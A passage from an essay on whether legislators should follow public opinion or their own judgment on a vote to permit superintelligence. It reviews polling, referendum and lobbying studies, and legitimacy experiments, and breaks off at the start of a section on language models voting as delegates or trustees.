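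That is some evidence that people don't choose between trustees and delegates purely by calculating which would help them, but it doesn't carry over well to superintelligence. The question named no issue, so respondents couldn't know which would help them. Before a vote on superintelligence, they would know. Opponents of superintelligence who had seen the polls would have a reason to call for delegates, and supporters who thought Congress was more permissive than the public would have a reason to call for trustees. A better test would ask people what they want on superintelligence, whether they think most others agree, and then whether their representative should act as a trustee or a delegate.

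Martini and Marzi conclude that these preferences may often depend more on how well people think democracy is working than on a settled principle. If so, widespread distrust of politicians on AI would make Americans more likely to demand that legislators act as delegates when voting on superintelligence than on other issues. Legislators could then earn more freedom to use their own judgment by showing that they take the danger seriously.

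### From poll answers to a considered vote

Fox News warns that the wording and order of questions can influence its poll results. Better wording would solve only part of the problem, because legislators and referendum voters have to do several things that poll respondents don't.

The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, tries to give respondents the arguments within the questionnaire. In its August 2025 questionnaire on AI, respondents read that some experts fear highly autonomous systems that humans could not control, and then read the view of other experts. Burke wanted decisions to come after the arguments, and these answers should be closer to that, although whoever writes the briefing chooses which arguments people hear. Respondents also read the briefing alone, and discussion may change their opinions further.

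Another decision is how much risk to accept. According to the Future of Life Institute, two-thirds of the adults in its survey put the chance that advanced AI would significantly harm humanity at 61 percent or more if companies developed it without proper safeguards. This is useful to a member who thinks the risk is far lower, because it suggests that part of the disagreement is about facts. But it doesn't show how much risk those people would accept, and "significant harm" need not mean extinction. A pollster could describe an authorization bill with specified safeguards, then ask people how much risk they would expect under it and how much they would accept.

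National polls reveal little about opinion in the individual districts and states that members of Congress represent. A national sample of 2,000 adults contains fewer than five people from the average House district. A delegate from Ohio's ninth district who cites a national poll is therefore following national opinion rather than the district's. Statistical models can estimate district opinion from larger samples. Members could also pay for local polls, but they would then choose the wording of the questions themselves.

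A referendum would count only the people who voted. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Bryson Gillette found that adults who were not bought in to superhuman AI were also older than average. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so a referendum held today would probably go against superintelligence by a wider margin than a poll of all adults would show. But a real referendum would follow months of advertising by companies with a lot of money at stake, and no poll has yet measured opinion under those conditions.

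## Records of what legislators think and how they vote

### What members of Congress have said

Pollsters have asked thousands of Americans about superintelligence, but no one appears to have done a representative survey of members of Congress on the subject. The nearest substitute is members' public statements. In January 2026 an independent researcher used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every member's statements on AI. The researcher then used GPT-4o to score members on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

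The search found nothing substantial from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members, from both parties, seemed to take AGI seriously. Those most worried about human extinction were mainly Democrats. Members of both parties often mentioned China, and the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China.

These scores are only a rough guide. The researcher called the method noisy and subjective, and found at least one small error among the quotations. One Republican was counted as taking AGI seriously based on a 2023 podcast. The 151 silent members may have firm opinions that no reporter has asked about, and those who do speak may be saying what they think voters want to hear. The November midterms have also changed who will sit in Congress from January 2027.

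The quotations are more informative than the scores because they show how members reason. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who enrolled in a master's program in machine learning in his seventies, argued against ignoring even a one-in-a-thousand risk of human extinction, because events that unlikely do happen. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said that humankind might have been better off without AI, but that it was too late to turn back and a race was under way. Westerman may want much the same future as a constituent who opposes superintelligence. If he voted to permit it, they would disagree about whether an American ban can stop anyone else, which is mostly a question of fact.

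### Surveys of other officials and a campaign in Britain

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. In 2022 the officials were almost evenly split on whether AI's effects up to 2100 would be good or bad overall. By 2023, 55 percent expected bad effects and 22 percent expected good ones.

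So politicians can change their minds about AI within a year, as voters can. This is a problem for trustees who cite the steadiness of legislators' judgment, although changing one's mind after ChatGPT was a sensible response to new evidence. In the survey, 52 percent of officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and only 30 percent felt adequately informed, which casts some doubt on the trustee's claim to be better informed. Members of Congress have more staff and can call expert witnesses, but many have no more technical training than a county commissioner. Hatz and colleagues asked about AI regulation in general, and an official who wants rules for hiring software may still want companies to build superintelligence.

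People who work on national security seem more worried about losing control of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026, including some from the legislative branch. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that most expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. Over half said the risk of humans losing control of AI, possibly catastrophically, was at or above the level they found acceptable. Most public polls don't compare estimated risk with acceptable risk in this way. But the respondents were not a random sample, and 93 percent had worked on AI policy. Someone who finds the risk unacceptable might also still think that losing to China is worse.

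In Britain, the pressure group ControlAI has asked parliamentarians to sign a statement calling for binding rules, though not a ban, on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 had signed. The Commons has 650 members and the Lords several hundred more, so the signatories were fewer than one in ten. The list records support but can't be used to count opponents, because ControlAI chose whom to approach and a member may decline to sign a campaign statement for many reasons.

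### Whether a divergence exists

The claim that Congress is more permissive than the public rests on three observations. The Sanders-Casar bill has not advanced, many members talk about AI as a race, and elite respondents in the seven-country survey cared somewhat less about safety than other respondents did. None of these measures what a majority of members wants.

Inaction is especially weak evidence that Congress disagrees with the public, because most bills die in committee whatever their merits, and this one was introduced six weeks before an election. It would be just as wrong to infer that Congress privately agrees. It is reasonable to suspect that legislators and the public differ on superintelligence, but no one has shown that they do.

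Finding out more would be fairly easy. A university could ask members or their senior staff the Bryson Gillette question about superhuman AI and promise them anonymity. In the House, supporters of a bill could start a discharge petition, which forces the bill out of committee if 218 members sign. The signatures are public, so constituents would learn which members were willing to have the vote, although some members who like a bill still refuse to sign against their own leaders.

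### Miller and Stokes

Until there is a roll-call vote on superintelligence, votes on other subjects are the best guide to how legislators treat their constituents' opinions. Warren Miller and Donald Stokes's classic 1963 American study used 1958 interviews with voters and House members from 116 districts, and compared voters' opinions with members' roll-call votes. The correlation was close to 0.6 on civil rights, about 0.3 on social welfare, and roughly zero on foreign policy. Members also judged their constituents' opinions fairly accurately on civil rights, but poorly on the other two subjects.

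The interviews covered only about a dozen voters per district on average, and Robert Erikson argued in 1978 that such small samples had made the link between opinion and votes look weaker than it was. The contrast between civil rights and foreign policy is harder to dismiss. Superintelligence now looks more like foreign policy in 1958, because much of the evidence is technical or secret and members can take their lead from the president. It might come to resemble civil rights if voters began to care intensely about it.

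Correlations also don't show how often members vote as their constituents want, as Matsusaka (2010) explained in *Popular Control of Public Policy*. Suppose 70 percent of members from districts that mildly oppose a law vote for it, as do 90 percent from districts that mildly support it. Members are responding to opinion, since support raises the chance of a yes vote by 20 points. But in the opposed districts, only 30 percent of members vote as their constituents want. Political scientists call the first measure responsiveness and the second congruence. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, points out that the two have no necessary connection in theory, so a member can be quite responsive without providing the congruence a delegate would want.

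### Swiss votes on identical proposals

Pollsters ask about the idea of a law, while legislators vote on its text, so poll results are hard to compare with legislators' votes. Swiss voters, however, often decide on exactly the proposal that parliament voted on, so researchers can compare each legislator's recorded vote with the result in the legislator's own canton. Constitutional amendments go to a referendum automatically, and opponents of an ordinary law can force one by collecting 50,000 signatures.

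Stadelmann, Portmann and Eichenberger (2013), in *Quantifying parliamentary representation of constituents' preferences with quasi-experimental data*, compared legislators' votes with those of their constituents on 118 proposals between 1996 and 2009. They found that a legislator was only "slightly" more likely to accept a proposal when constituents accepted it. An earlier version of the paper (2011), using 102 proposals, put the increase at 16.8 percentage points. For the upper house, Stadelmann, Portmann and Eichenberger (2012), in *Evaluating the median voter model's explanatory power*, found a smaller increase of 8.4 points across 24 referendums. A model in which senators follow the typical voter in their canton explained their votes 17.6 points better than one in which they vote at random.

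The same three economists also reported that individual legislators strayed further from voters in cantons that elect many members. *District magnitude and representation of the majority's preferences* (Carey and Hix, 2012) replicated this but found that members from cantons with a few seats matched the majority more often than members from cantons with either one seat or many.

The outcome, though, depends on how the group votes. In *The law of large districts*, Stadelmann, Portmann and Eichenberger (2014) proposed that the majority of a large delegation can be closer to voters even when each member is further away. If nine members each independently match the canton with probability 0.6, a majority matches it with probability 0.73. Condorcet's theorem relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness, because both assume that members err independently, and members of one party who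 follow the same leader do not.

Swiss legislators also know that they can vote on their own judgment fairly safely, because voters can reject a law they dislike in a referendum. Some of the agreement between legislators and voters may come from voters following the advice of the parties they support. American legislators voting on superintelligence would have no referendum to correct their decisions, so departing from public opinion would have larger consequences. Swiss data can't show whether they would therefore depart from it less often.

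### American state laws that went to a referendum

Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, made a similar comparison in the United States, where 23 states let citizens force a popular vote on a new law by petition. The study covers 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws in ten states between 2000 and 2022. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had voted at random.

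This figure probably underestimates congruence for laws in general, since people mostly challenge laws they expect the public to dislike. Congruence was 80 percent on the laws that voters upheld and 49 percent on those they repealed. Giger, Klüver and Witko (2019), in *Electoral Vulnerability, Party Affiliation, and Dyadic Constituency Responsiveness in U.S. Legislatures*, studied 818 state legislators and 27 referendums, most of which the legislatures had sent to voters. Matsusaka reports that they found congruence of about 79 percent.

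Members' ideology mattered far more than their constituents' views. When a member's general ideology and the district's vote agreed, the member voted with the district 93 percent of the time. When they conflicted, the member did so 28 percent of the time. In conflicts where more than 70 percent of the district's voters were on one side, the figure was 24 percent, so uncertainty about what the district wanted explains little of this. Matsusaka also estimated how likely a typical member was to vote for a law at different levels of district support.

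| District support for the law | Member's ideology opposes it | Member in the ideological center | Member's ideology favors it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 49% | 78% |
| 50% | 35% | 61% | 86% |
| 60% | 50% | 72% | 94% |

Raising district support from 40 to 60 percent made a member who was ideologically opposed 30 percentage points more likely to vote yes. But replacing the member with one of the opposite ideology changed the chance of a yes vote by about 50 points.

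These members voted by their own views, so they were trustees in the loose sense. Burke probably would not have admired them, because he defended judgment formed by hearing the arguments. A vote predictable from a member's party before the hearings began shows little sign of that.

Districts and their members were on the same ideological side in 88 percent of cases, and the rate was just as high when the member voted against the district. Those votes usually happened because the district departed from its own ideology on one issue, as when a Republican district wants a higher minimum wage, and the member didn't follow. This should worry a delegate who wants a vote on superintelligence, because opposition to superintelligence is common among both parties' voters. If party leaders turn AI into a partisan issue, members of one party would face many districts whose views on superintelligence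 don't fit their usual politics.

For a rough projection from these figures, suppose every district opposes superintelligence, 60 percent of members would permit it and 40 percent would forbid it, and members give way to their districts as often as they did in these states. About 72 percent of the members who favor permitting it and 7 percent of those who favor forbidding it would vote to permit, which is 46 percent of the chamber. A prohibition bill would get 54 percent, enough for a simple majority but not under a 60 percent rule. If more than about two-thirds of members started out permissive, the bill would fail even by a simple majority. Partial responsiveness can therefore reverse only a moderate divergence between members and their districts. The projection makes the strong assumption that state legislators' habits on gambling and charter schools carry over to Congress and to a possible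 catastrophe.

### Whether direct democracy brings laws closer to opinion

A law can differ from what most people want even if many legislators follow their districts. In 2003, 92 percent of California legislators voted with their districts on a health insurance law, the highest figure in the 2025 study, but voters later repealed the law.

Matsusaka's 2010 study looked at laws instead of legislators. It covered ten high-profile yes-or-no issues, such as the death penalty, in all 50 states. State law matched majority opinion 59 percent of the time, and a match was 18 to 19 percent more likely in states where citizens can propose laws through an initiative. In related work, Matsusaka found that the gap between initiative states and other states was largest where opinion was most lopsided. When at least 80 percent of the public was on one side, 82 percent of initiative states had the law the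 majority wanted, compared with 46 percent of other states.

About a third of the cases had almost no survey responses, so Matsusaka estimated opinion in those cases from the state's general ideology. Leaving them out changed the results little. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, who used national polls to estimate opinion in each state, found a similar overall level of congruence but did not find the same effects of institutions. States with initiatives may also differ from others in ways that affect congruence.

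Leemann and Wasserfallen (2016), in *The Democratic Effect of Direct Democracy*, offered an explanation for the mixed results. If politicians and voters already agree, a right to call referendums has nothing to correct. In their model, a government wants a law and voters can block it at a cost *c*, mostly the work of collecting signatures and campaigning. Voters' support for the law is *x*, between 0 and 1. They lose *x* + *c* if they block it and 1 − *x* if they let it stand, so they block it only if

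*x* ≤ (1 − *c*)/2.

With *c* at 0.35, they act only if support is at or below 0.325. A law with support of 0.4 survives even though most people oppose it, and a government that foresees this has little reason not to pass it. The right to a referendum therefore has the most effect when the government and voters are far apart. Surveys of politicians and voters in the Swiss cantons on ten policies fit this prediction. Direct democracy had no effect where politicians and voters agreed, and its effect grew with the gap between them.

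Leemann and Wasserfallen expected direct democracy to bring smaller benefits in the United States, because elections already keep politicians close to voters on the main left-right dispute, and most American issues divide people along the same lines. Superintelligence so far doesn't, so it may be an exception. However, Americans have no national initiative or referendum. Voters in a state could use an initiative to forbid building superintelligence there, but a company could then move the work to another state.

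*Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirmed that state laws often fail to match public opinion, but found some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were more likely to change a law to match opinion when the majority was large.

### Members who misjudge their constituents

A legislator who tries to act as a delegate can fail by misjudging what constituents think. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 to estimate opinion in their districts on nine issues, and compared the answers with estimates from large surveys. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans by much more. Giger and colleagues report that conservatives contacted legislators more often, especially Republican legislators, which is the likely reason for the error. Jean-Benoit Pilet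 and colleagues later interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and found that most also overestimated how conservative the public was.

On superintelligence, the opinions members hear would be skewed in a different way. AI companies employ lobbyists who can visit an office every week, and people who fear extinction write long letters, but constituents who would only mildly prefer that nobody built it don't contact their members. Published polls should reduce the error, though they give national figures, and each camp can quote the question that suits it.

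Legislators' misjudgment of public opinion doesn't explain every vote they cast against it. In 2000 Alaska's legislature passed a law allowing people to hunt wolves with the help of aircraft, by 14 votes to 5 in the senate and 27 to 11 in the house. Voters had banned that form of hunting in an initiative less than four years earlier, so every member could look up how their district had voted. Voters then rejected the new law, with majorities against it in 29 of the 40 house districts. About half of the members had voted against a known majority in their districts, and Matsusaka concludes that they had not simply misjudged opinion there.

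### Whether voters punish unpopular votes

In a 2002 study of House elections from 1956 to 1996, Brandice Canes-Wrone, David Brady and John Cogan found that the more members voted with their party, the lower their share of the vote and their chance of keeping the seat. This was true even of members in safe seats. The study controlled for the district's ideology, the quality of the challenger and campaign spending.

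Later research has made the penalty look smaller. Adam Bonica and Gary Cox argued in 2018 that it shrank after 1994, when control of the House became uncertain and voters began to care more about which party won it than about their own member's record. Matsusaka says that recent studies usually detect a penalty for voting against constituents, but one too small to provide a strong incentive. In the state referendum data, members who had barely won their last election voted with their districts hardly more often than those who had won by 40 points, and members whom term limits barred from running again voted much as before. Giger and colleagues, however, found that members who were running again voted with their constituents somewhat more often, and that Democrats, but not Republicans, followed voters more closely after a narrow win.

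Other studies offer more evidence that voters hold legislators accountable. Ansolabehere and Jones (2010) asked Americans how they would have voted on important bills in Congress and how they believed their representative had voted, and concluded that constituents respond strongly to whether the two match. Eichenberger, Stadelmann and Portmann (2012), in *Voters elect politicians who closely matched their preferences*, followed Swiss members who left the lower house to run for the upper one. Those who had voted with their constituents were considerably more likely to win. These findings are compatible with the less favorable ones if voters reward agreement but members rarely change a particular vote to gain that reward.

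Most of this evidence concerns a whole record or an ordinary bill. A vote on superintelligence could well be as famous as the 2010 vote on health-care reform, which is probably the best comparison. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues estimated that Democrats who supported the reform lost so many votes that it may have cost the party its House majority that year. Constituents saw those members as further from their own views than members who had voted no. The Democrats passed the reform knowing that it was risky, so even a serious threat of defeat didn't make them all act as delegates.

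### The 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have kept states from enforcing most of their own AI rules for years. Polls at the time showed that voters opposed it by wide margins, while AI companies and their investors wanted it. The vote looks like strong evidence that Congress follows public opinion over industry money.

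In May the House had passed the same bill, with a ten-year moratorium in it, by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no. A no from her would have defeated the bill. Few voters had heard of the provision either, so we can learn little from the House vote about whether members were willing to defy them.

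Several groups besides the general public also pressed senators to reject the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to losing their powers. Child-safety campaigners feared losing state laws that protect minors, and musicians in Tennessee feared losing a law against copying their voices. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, but then abandoned it and moved to strike the whole provision. After that, the moratorium was certain to fail. Even Cruz voted to strike it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who didn't.

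Cruz's vote suggests that some senators joined the winning side because voting to keep a provision that was sure to fail would have achieved nothing and given opponents material for an attack ad. The vote is also nearly useless for measuring responsiveness, because researchers look for differences between members whose constituents disagree, and here 99 senators from very different states voted the same way. Public hostility probably made the moratorium easier to abandon, but it is impossible to tell from the roll call whether that hostility would have been enough without the governors.

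The vote was also easier than one on superintelligence would be, because legislators did not have to decide how dangerous AI is. Conservatives could vote to strike the provision out of respect for states' rights, and progressives out of support for regulation. A federal ban on superintelligence would split that coalition because it would require a new national power that many of the same conservatives oppose. The vote did not settle the matter, as Republican leaders tried to override state AI laws again that autumn, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge them.

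### Lobbying and election spending

Interest groups can weaken or strengthen the link between members and voters. Giger and Klüver, in *Voting against your constituents?*, used 118 Swiss referendums and the votes of 448 members of parliament to compare sectional groups, which defend an industry or occupation, with cause groups, which campaign for a principle. They argued that sectional groups give members a reason to vote against their constituents and that cause groups bring members and constituents closer together, and they found that groups made a considerable difference. But Portmann, Eichenberger and Stadelmann (2015), in *How Lobbying Affects Representation*, found no effect of either kind in the Swiss upper house, whose members are elected by majority vote instead of proportional representation. Congress resembles the upper house in that respect, although American campaigns cost far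 more.

In the AI dispute, companies are the sectional groups and safety organizations are mostly cause groups. Both spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation. Meta also set up its own committees. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Because Anthropic is itself an AI company, its donation makes the distinction between sectional and cause groups less clear.

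If $125 million were spread evenly over every House and Senate race in 2026, each would get about $270,000, too little to matter in most of them. Concentrating the money on ten races would put $12.5 million into each, and members everywhere would notice who lost. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Some of the advertisements against him attacked his past work for the data company Palantir and its contracts with immigration authorities. Bores lost, and although one defeat in a crowded race is poor evidence that the money decided it, the loss may still deter another member considering a similar bill.

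Such advertising makes it harder to act as a delegate when constituents oppose superintelligence but rank AI low among their concerns. If a member follows their wishes on AI and then faces a month of advertisements about immigration, those constituents won't save the member's seat. The voters who remove the member may never learn that AI was the reason for the advertisements. If the money is spent persuading people that a ban would let China win, it can also change opinion itself, and a delegate would then be following a majority that the industry had helped to create.

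For trustees, the choice of candidates is the greater problem. If members vote by their own views and seldom change their votes for fear of losing, as the state referendum votes suggest, a donor gains more by helping the right person win a primary than by threatening someone already in office. A candidate who sincerely believes that superintelligence will be safe can accept the industry's help, vote honestly on every bill and still vote as its backers hoped. Safety groups can likewise back a candidate who sincerely supports a ban. Voters could still choose well among such candidates if they knew each one's position on superintelligence before the primary, but they can't learn it from an advertisement about Palantir.

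## Experiments on responsiveness, explanation and acceptance

Researchers can rarely tell from a voting record whether a member followed constituents or simply agreed with them. Experiments can separate the two by randomly selecting which legislators see a poll and which voters get a letter. Researchers cannot randomly assign a vote on superintelligence, so the experiments concern matters such as state budgets, school rules and small sums of money.

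### Telling legislators what constituents think

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature met in a special session to consider the governor's spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their constituents. Butler and Nickerson concluded that legislators want to follow constituents' opinion more closely than they normally do, and can when they are given solid information about it.

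This is encouraging for supporters of the delegate view, since legislators often misjudge what constituents think and the experiment suggests that this error can be corrected. But New Mexico's 112 legislators were unpaid and had few staff, so a free district poll was probably more useful to them than it would be to a member of Congress. Half of that legislature is at most 56 people, so any estimate is imprecise. Many members also probably had no firm view on the governor's spending plans, whereas a senator who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone, or that China is about to build it, has a much stronger reason to disregard a poll.

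The true effect could be larger than the comparison suggests if legislators who saw the results told colleagues who hadn't, because both groups would then have changed their votes. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2015) reanalyzed the data on that assumption and estimated a total effect nearly twice as large. The estimate depended on a measure of ideological closeness between legislators, but a coding error had scored them all as equally close. After correcting the error in 2016, Coppock found too little evidence to say that secondhand information had changed anyone's vote.

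Kalla and Porter (2020) later got more discouraging results in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, when they invited 2,346 sitting legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on a website. Despite repeated reminders, only 11 percent did so in the first of two experiments and 2.3 percent in the second. Those who looked were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions than before. Adam Thal corrected politicians' beliefs about how many constituents were struggling financially, but according to the Niskanen Center, the politicians' own opinions did not change.

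These results are compatible with the New Mexico result. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators a poll on proposals they were about to vote on, while Kalla and Porter offered general information that legislators had to look up, and measured beliefs instead of votes. A group that wanted members of Congress to act as delegates on superintelligence should therefore poll each district on the bill itself and deliver the results shortly before the roll call. Butler and Nickerson had about 150 respondents for each of New Mexico's 70 House districts. Matching that in all 435 U.S. House districts would take about 66,000 interviews, which would be expensive, but either side could easily afford it.

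Members might still find reasons to discount the answers. In 2016 Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes reported experiments in which American state and local officials tended to assume that constituents who disagreed with them knew less about the issue. That assumption is especially tempting on a technical subject like this one, even though opposition to superintelligence was highest among the Americans who scored best on Bryson Gillette's knowledge test.

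### Explaining an unpopular vote

Pitkin would let representatives depart from their constituents' wishes if they had a good explanation. A member thinking about re-election will also want to know whether voters will accept the explanation.

*The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* describes two experiments in which David Broockman and Daniel Butler persuaded American state legislators to send constituents official letters with randomly assigned contents. They first surveyed constituents to find where they disagreed with their legislator. In the first experiment, some of these people got a letter in which the legislator took the opposite position to theirs, and others got no letter. In the second, some letters gave hardly any justification for the legislator's position and others argued for it at length. A later telephone survey, which did not mention the letters,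 found that many people had moved toward their legislator's position. They also didn't think worse of a legislator who had disagreed with them. The long arguments made little difference to either result.

This is only partly reassuring for a trustee. Voters gave these legislators room to disagree whether or not they had heard a good reason, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that an explanation meets Pitkin's standard. If a letter can change constituents' minds, a delegate who writes to the district about superintelligence and then polls it will partly measure the letter's effect.

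The legislators in these experiments had agreed to take part, and presumably would have refused if the issue might have lost them their seats. No opponent wrote to the same voters to attack them. A vote to permit superintelligence would probably draw more attention. Democrats had many months to explain the 2010 health-care reform, but those who voted for it still seem to have lost votes because of it.

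For a study published in 2015, Christian Grose, Neil Malhotra and Robert Van Houweling arranged for US senators to receive letters about immigration from people on opposite sides of the issue, then compared the replies. Most senators tailored their explanation to the recipient. The researchers then showed such explanations to members of the public in a survey experiment. Tailored explanations won senators more support, especially from people who disagreed with the senator's vote.

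So the choice of reasons may matter, even though the length of the explanation doesn't seem to. A senator who votes to permit superintelligence could write to one constituent about cures for cancer and to another about the safety conditions in the bill. Both letters could be true, but neither reader would learn how the senator had weighed the two. Voters would be better protected if each member published one explanation for everybody.

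In Swedish research using a survey experiment and a real case, Esaiasson and colleagues found that politicians gained more acceptance for a decision by listening to citizens and explaining themselves than by adapting to majority opinion. But people who disliked the decision were reluctant to believe that politicians had listened, and these are the people a trustee most needs to convince. *Majority representation and legitimacy* (2022), which uses survey experiments about the European Union, gives majority opinion more weight. It argues that citizens care whether a policy has majority support even when they disagree with the majority. If this is right, explaining a decision can reduce the objection to overruling the public but probably can't remove it.

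### Accepting a referendum or a legislature's vote

Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson tested whether people accept a decision more readily if they make it themselves. They gave Swedish high school classes about $290 each on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a class celebration. Students discussed the choice, usually for about 20 minutes, and the class then decided by a randomly assigned method, such as a direct vote, a vote by elected representatives or a decision by an expert. Afterwards students rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept the result. The first experiment covered 483 students in 21 classes. The researchers concluded from it that "personal involvement is the main factor generating legitimacy beliefs", as quoted by Towfigh, Goerg and colleagues (2016) in *Do direct-democratic procedures lead to higher acceptance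 than political representation?*

The same group became less optimistic after running many more tests. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, analyzed 28 experimental comparisons, most of them based on short hypothetical stories. Eight compared a direct vote with a decision by representatives. The table shows how much a direct vote raised acceptance, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much getting the preferred outcome raised it.

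| People and issue | Number | Effect of a direct vote | Effect of getting one's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelers at a railway station, religious symbols in schools | 299 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Teachers and school staff, religious symbols | 131 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| High school students, religious symbols | 274 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Political science students, religious symbols | 77 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| High school students, seizing cell phones | 181 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
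| High school students, hypothetical money | 65 | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| High school students, real money | 240 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Random sample of Swedish adults, ban on begging | 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

In the direct-vote column, only the 0.07 and the two 0.08s are statistically significant, while every figure in the last column is. Getting one's way mattered least when the money was real, which is a reason to be careful with the hypothetical stories. Even with real money, it mattered about twice as much as having a direct vote.

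The last row is the most useful for a national decision, because the sample was random and the issue was in the news. Respondents rated a local referendum 0.123 points fairer than a council decision. Willingness to accept the result was 0.467 higher for each additional point of perceived fairness. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain in acceptance of 0.057. But the referendum also had a small direct effect on acceptance of −0.034, which left a total gain of 0.024, too small to distinguish from zero. People can therefore sincerely prefer referendums without being much more willing to accept losing one.

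Two of the 28 comparisons closely resemble the choice between trustees and delegates. Esaiasson and colleagues varied whether representatives could decide freely or had to follow a mandate from the people who elected them, once in a story about religious symbols and once in classes deciding about real money. Neither test found a significant effect on acceptance. With samples of 280 and 112 students, the tests could have missed a small effect, but they provide no evidence that voters would accept a loss more easily from delegates than from trustees.

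In some classes, the experimenters favored the side that had lost and made everyone vote again. Acceptance was 0.135 higher in classes where they stayed neutral, a bigger difference than that between using a direct vote and using representatives. A government that held a second referendum on superintelligence because it disliked the first result could easily lose any goodwill the first had earned.

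Discussion also seems to matter more to people who have no vote. In the second classroom experiment, with 215 students, Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam's *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs* compared a direct vote with a decision by the teacher. A chance to discuss the question first made the teacher's decision seem fairer but had no such effect on the direct vote. If Congress decides about superintelligence without a referendum, public hearings could therefore be worth holding to increase acceptance as well as to gather evidence.

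### Losers, turnout and the size of the majority

Sofie Marien and Hannah Werner have objected to comparing the effect of a procedure with the effect of getting one's way. No procedure can give both sides what they want, so a government needs to know whether losers are more willing to accept defeat under one procedure than another. In Marien and Werner's experiments, losers viewed decisions more favorably when citizens had helped to make them.

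This is the right comparison, but it doesn't strengthen the case for the referendum in the Swedish data. Esaiasson and colleagues looked for signs that a procedure helped losers more than winners and found none, so the gain of 0.024 is also the best estimate for losers. Taking part may help more when it involves more than marking a ballot, or people may react differently when the issue matters more to them.

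Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical referendums on EU membership, and found that perceived legitimacy depended on the turnout, the size of the majority and whether the respondent liked the outcome. *Beyond the Ballot* (2024) extended this research to seven European countries and again found that turnout and margin mattered. Respondents also worried, reasonably, about false majorities. If 40 percent of the electorate votes and 51 percent of those voters choose to permit superintelligence, about 20 percent of the electorate has approved it.

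These findings suggest that many people would not see a bare majority on a low turnout as the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence demands. A law could require, say, 60 percent of the votes and the support of 40 percent of all registered voters before anyone may build superintelligence. With a turnout of 50 percent, 80 percent of those voting would then have to agree. Supporters of building would complain, with some justification, that opponents could win by staying home, since an authorization rule would in effect count absent voters as refusing.

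### Perceived legitimacy and moral legitimacy

All these experiments measure perceived legitimacy, which is whether people regard a decision as fair and are willing to accept it. Moral legitimacy is whether they have good reason to regard it as fair and accept it. A decision can have either kind without the other. If a company misled people with false safety data, nearly everyone might accept a vote to build superintelligence. The vote would still lack moral legitimacy, because people had agreed to a different risk from the one they would face. Conversely, voters might angrily reject the result of a fair and well-informed referendum because they had lost.

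The distinction limits what either side can conclude from the Swedish results. A trustee can't infer from the small gain in acceptance that referendums are unnecessary, because the argument from consent entitles people to a say even if having one makes none of them more satisfied. Nor does a survey in which people call direct votes fairer settle the matter for supporters of referendums, since the respondents didn't include the children and foreigners who would share the danger.

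Perceived legitimacy still has practical value, because people who think a ban is legitimate are more likely to obey it and to report those who don't. But perceived legitimacy is only one consideration among several, and a government can also raise it by misleading people.

### Language models as delegates and trustees

No one has randomly assigned real legislators to act as trustees or delegates, but researchers have done so with language models. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans with varied backgrounds. Four models, now several generations old, then voted on US policy questions on behalf of each person.

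As delegates, the models simply predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off the person would be after a yes vote and after a no vote, using scores from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The trustee's total for each option was

*U* = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + … + *α*⁵*u*₅,

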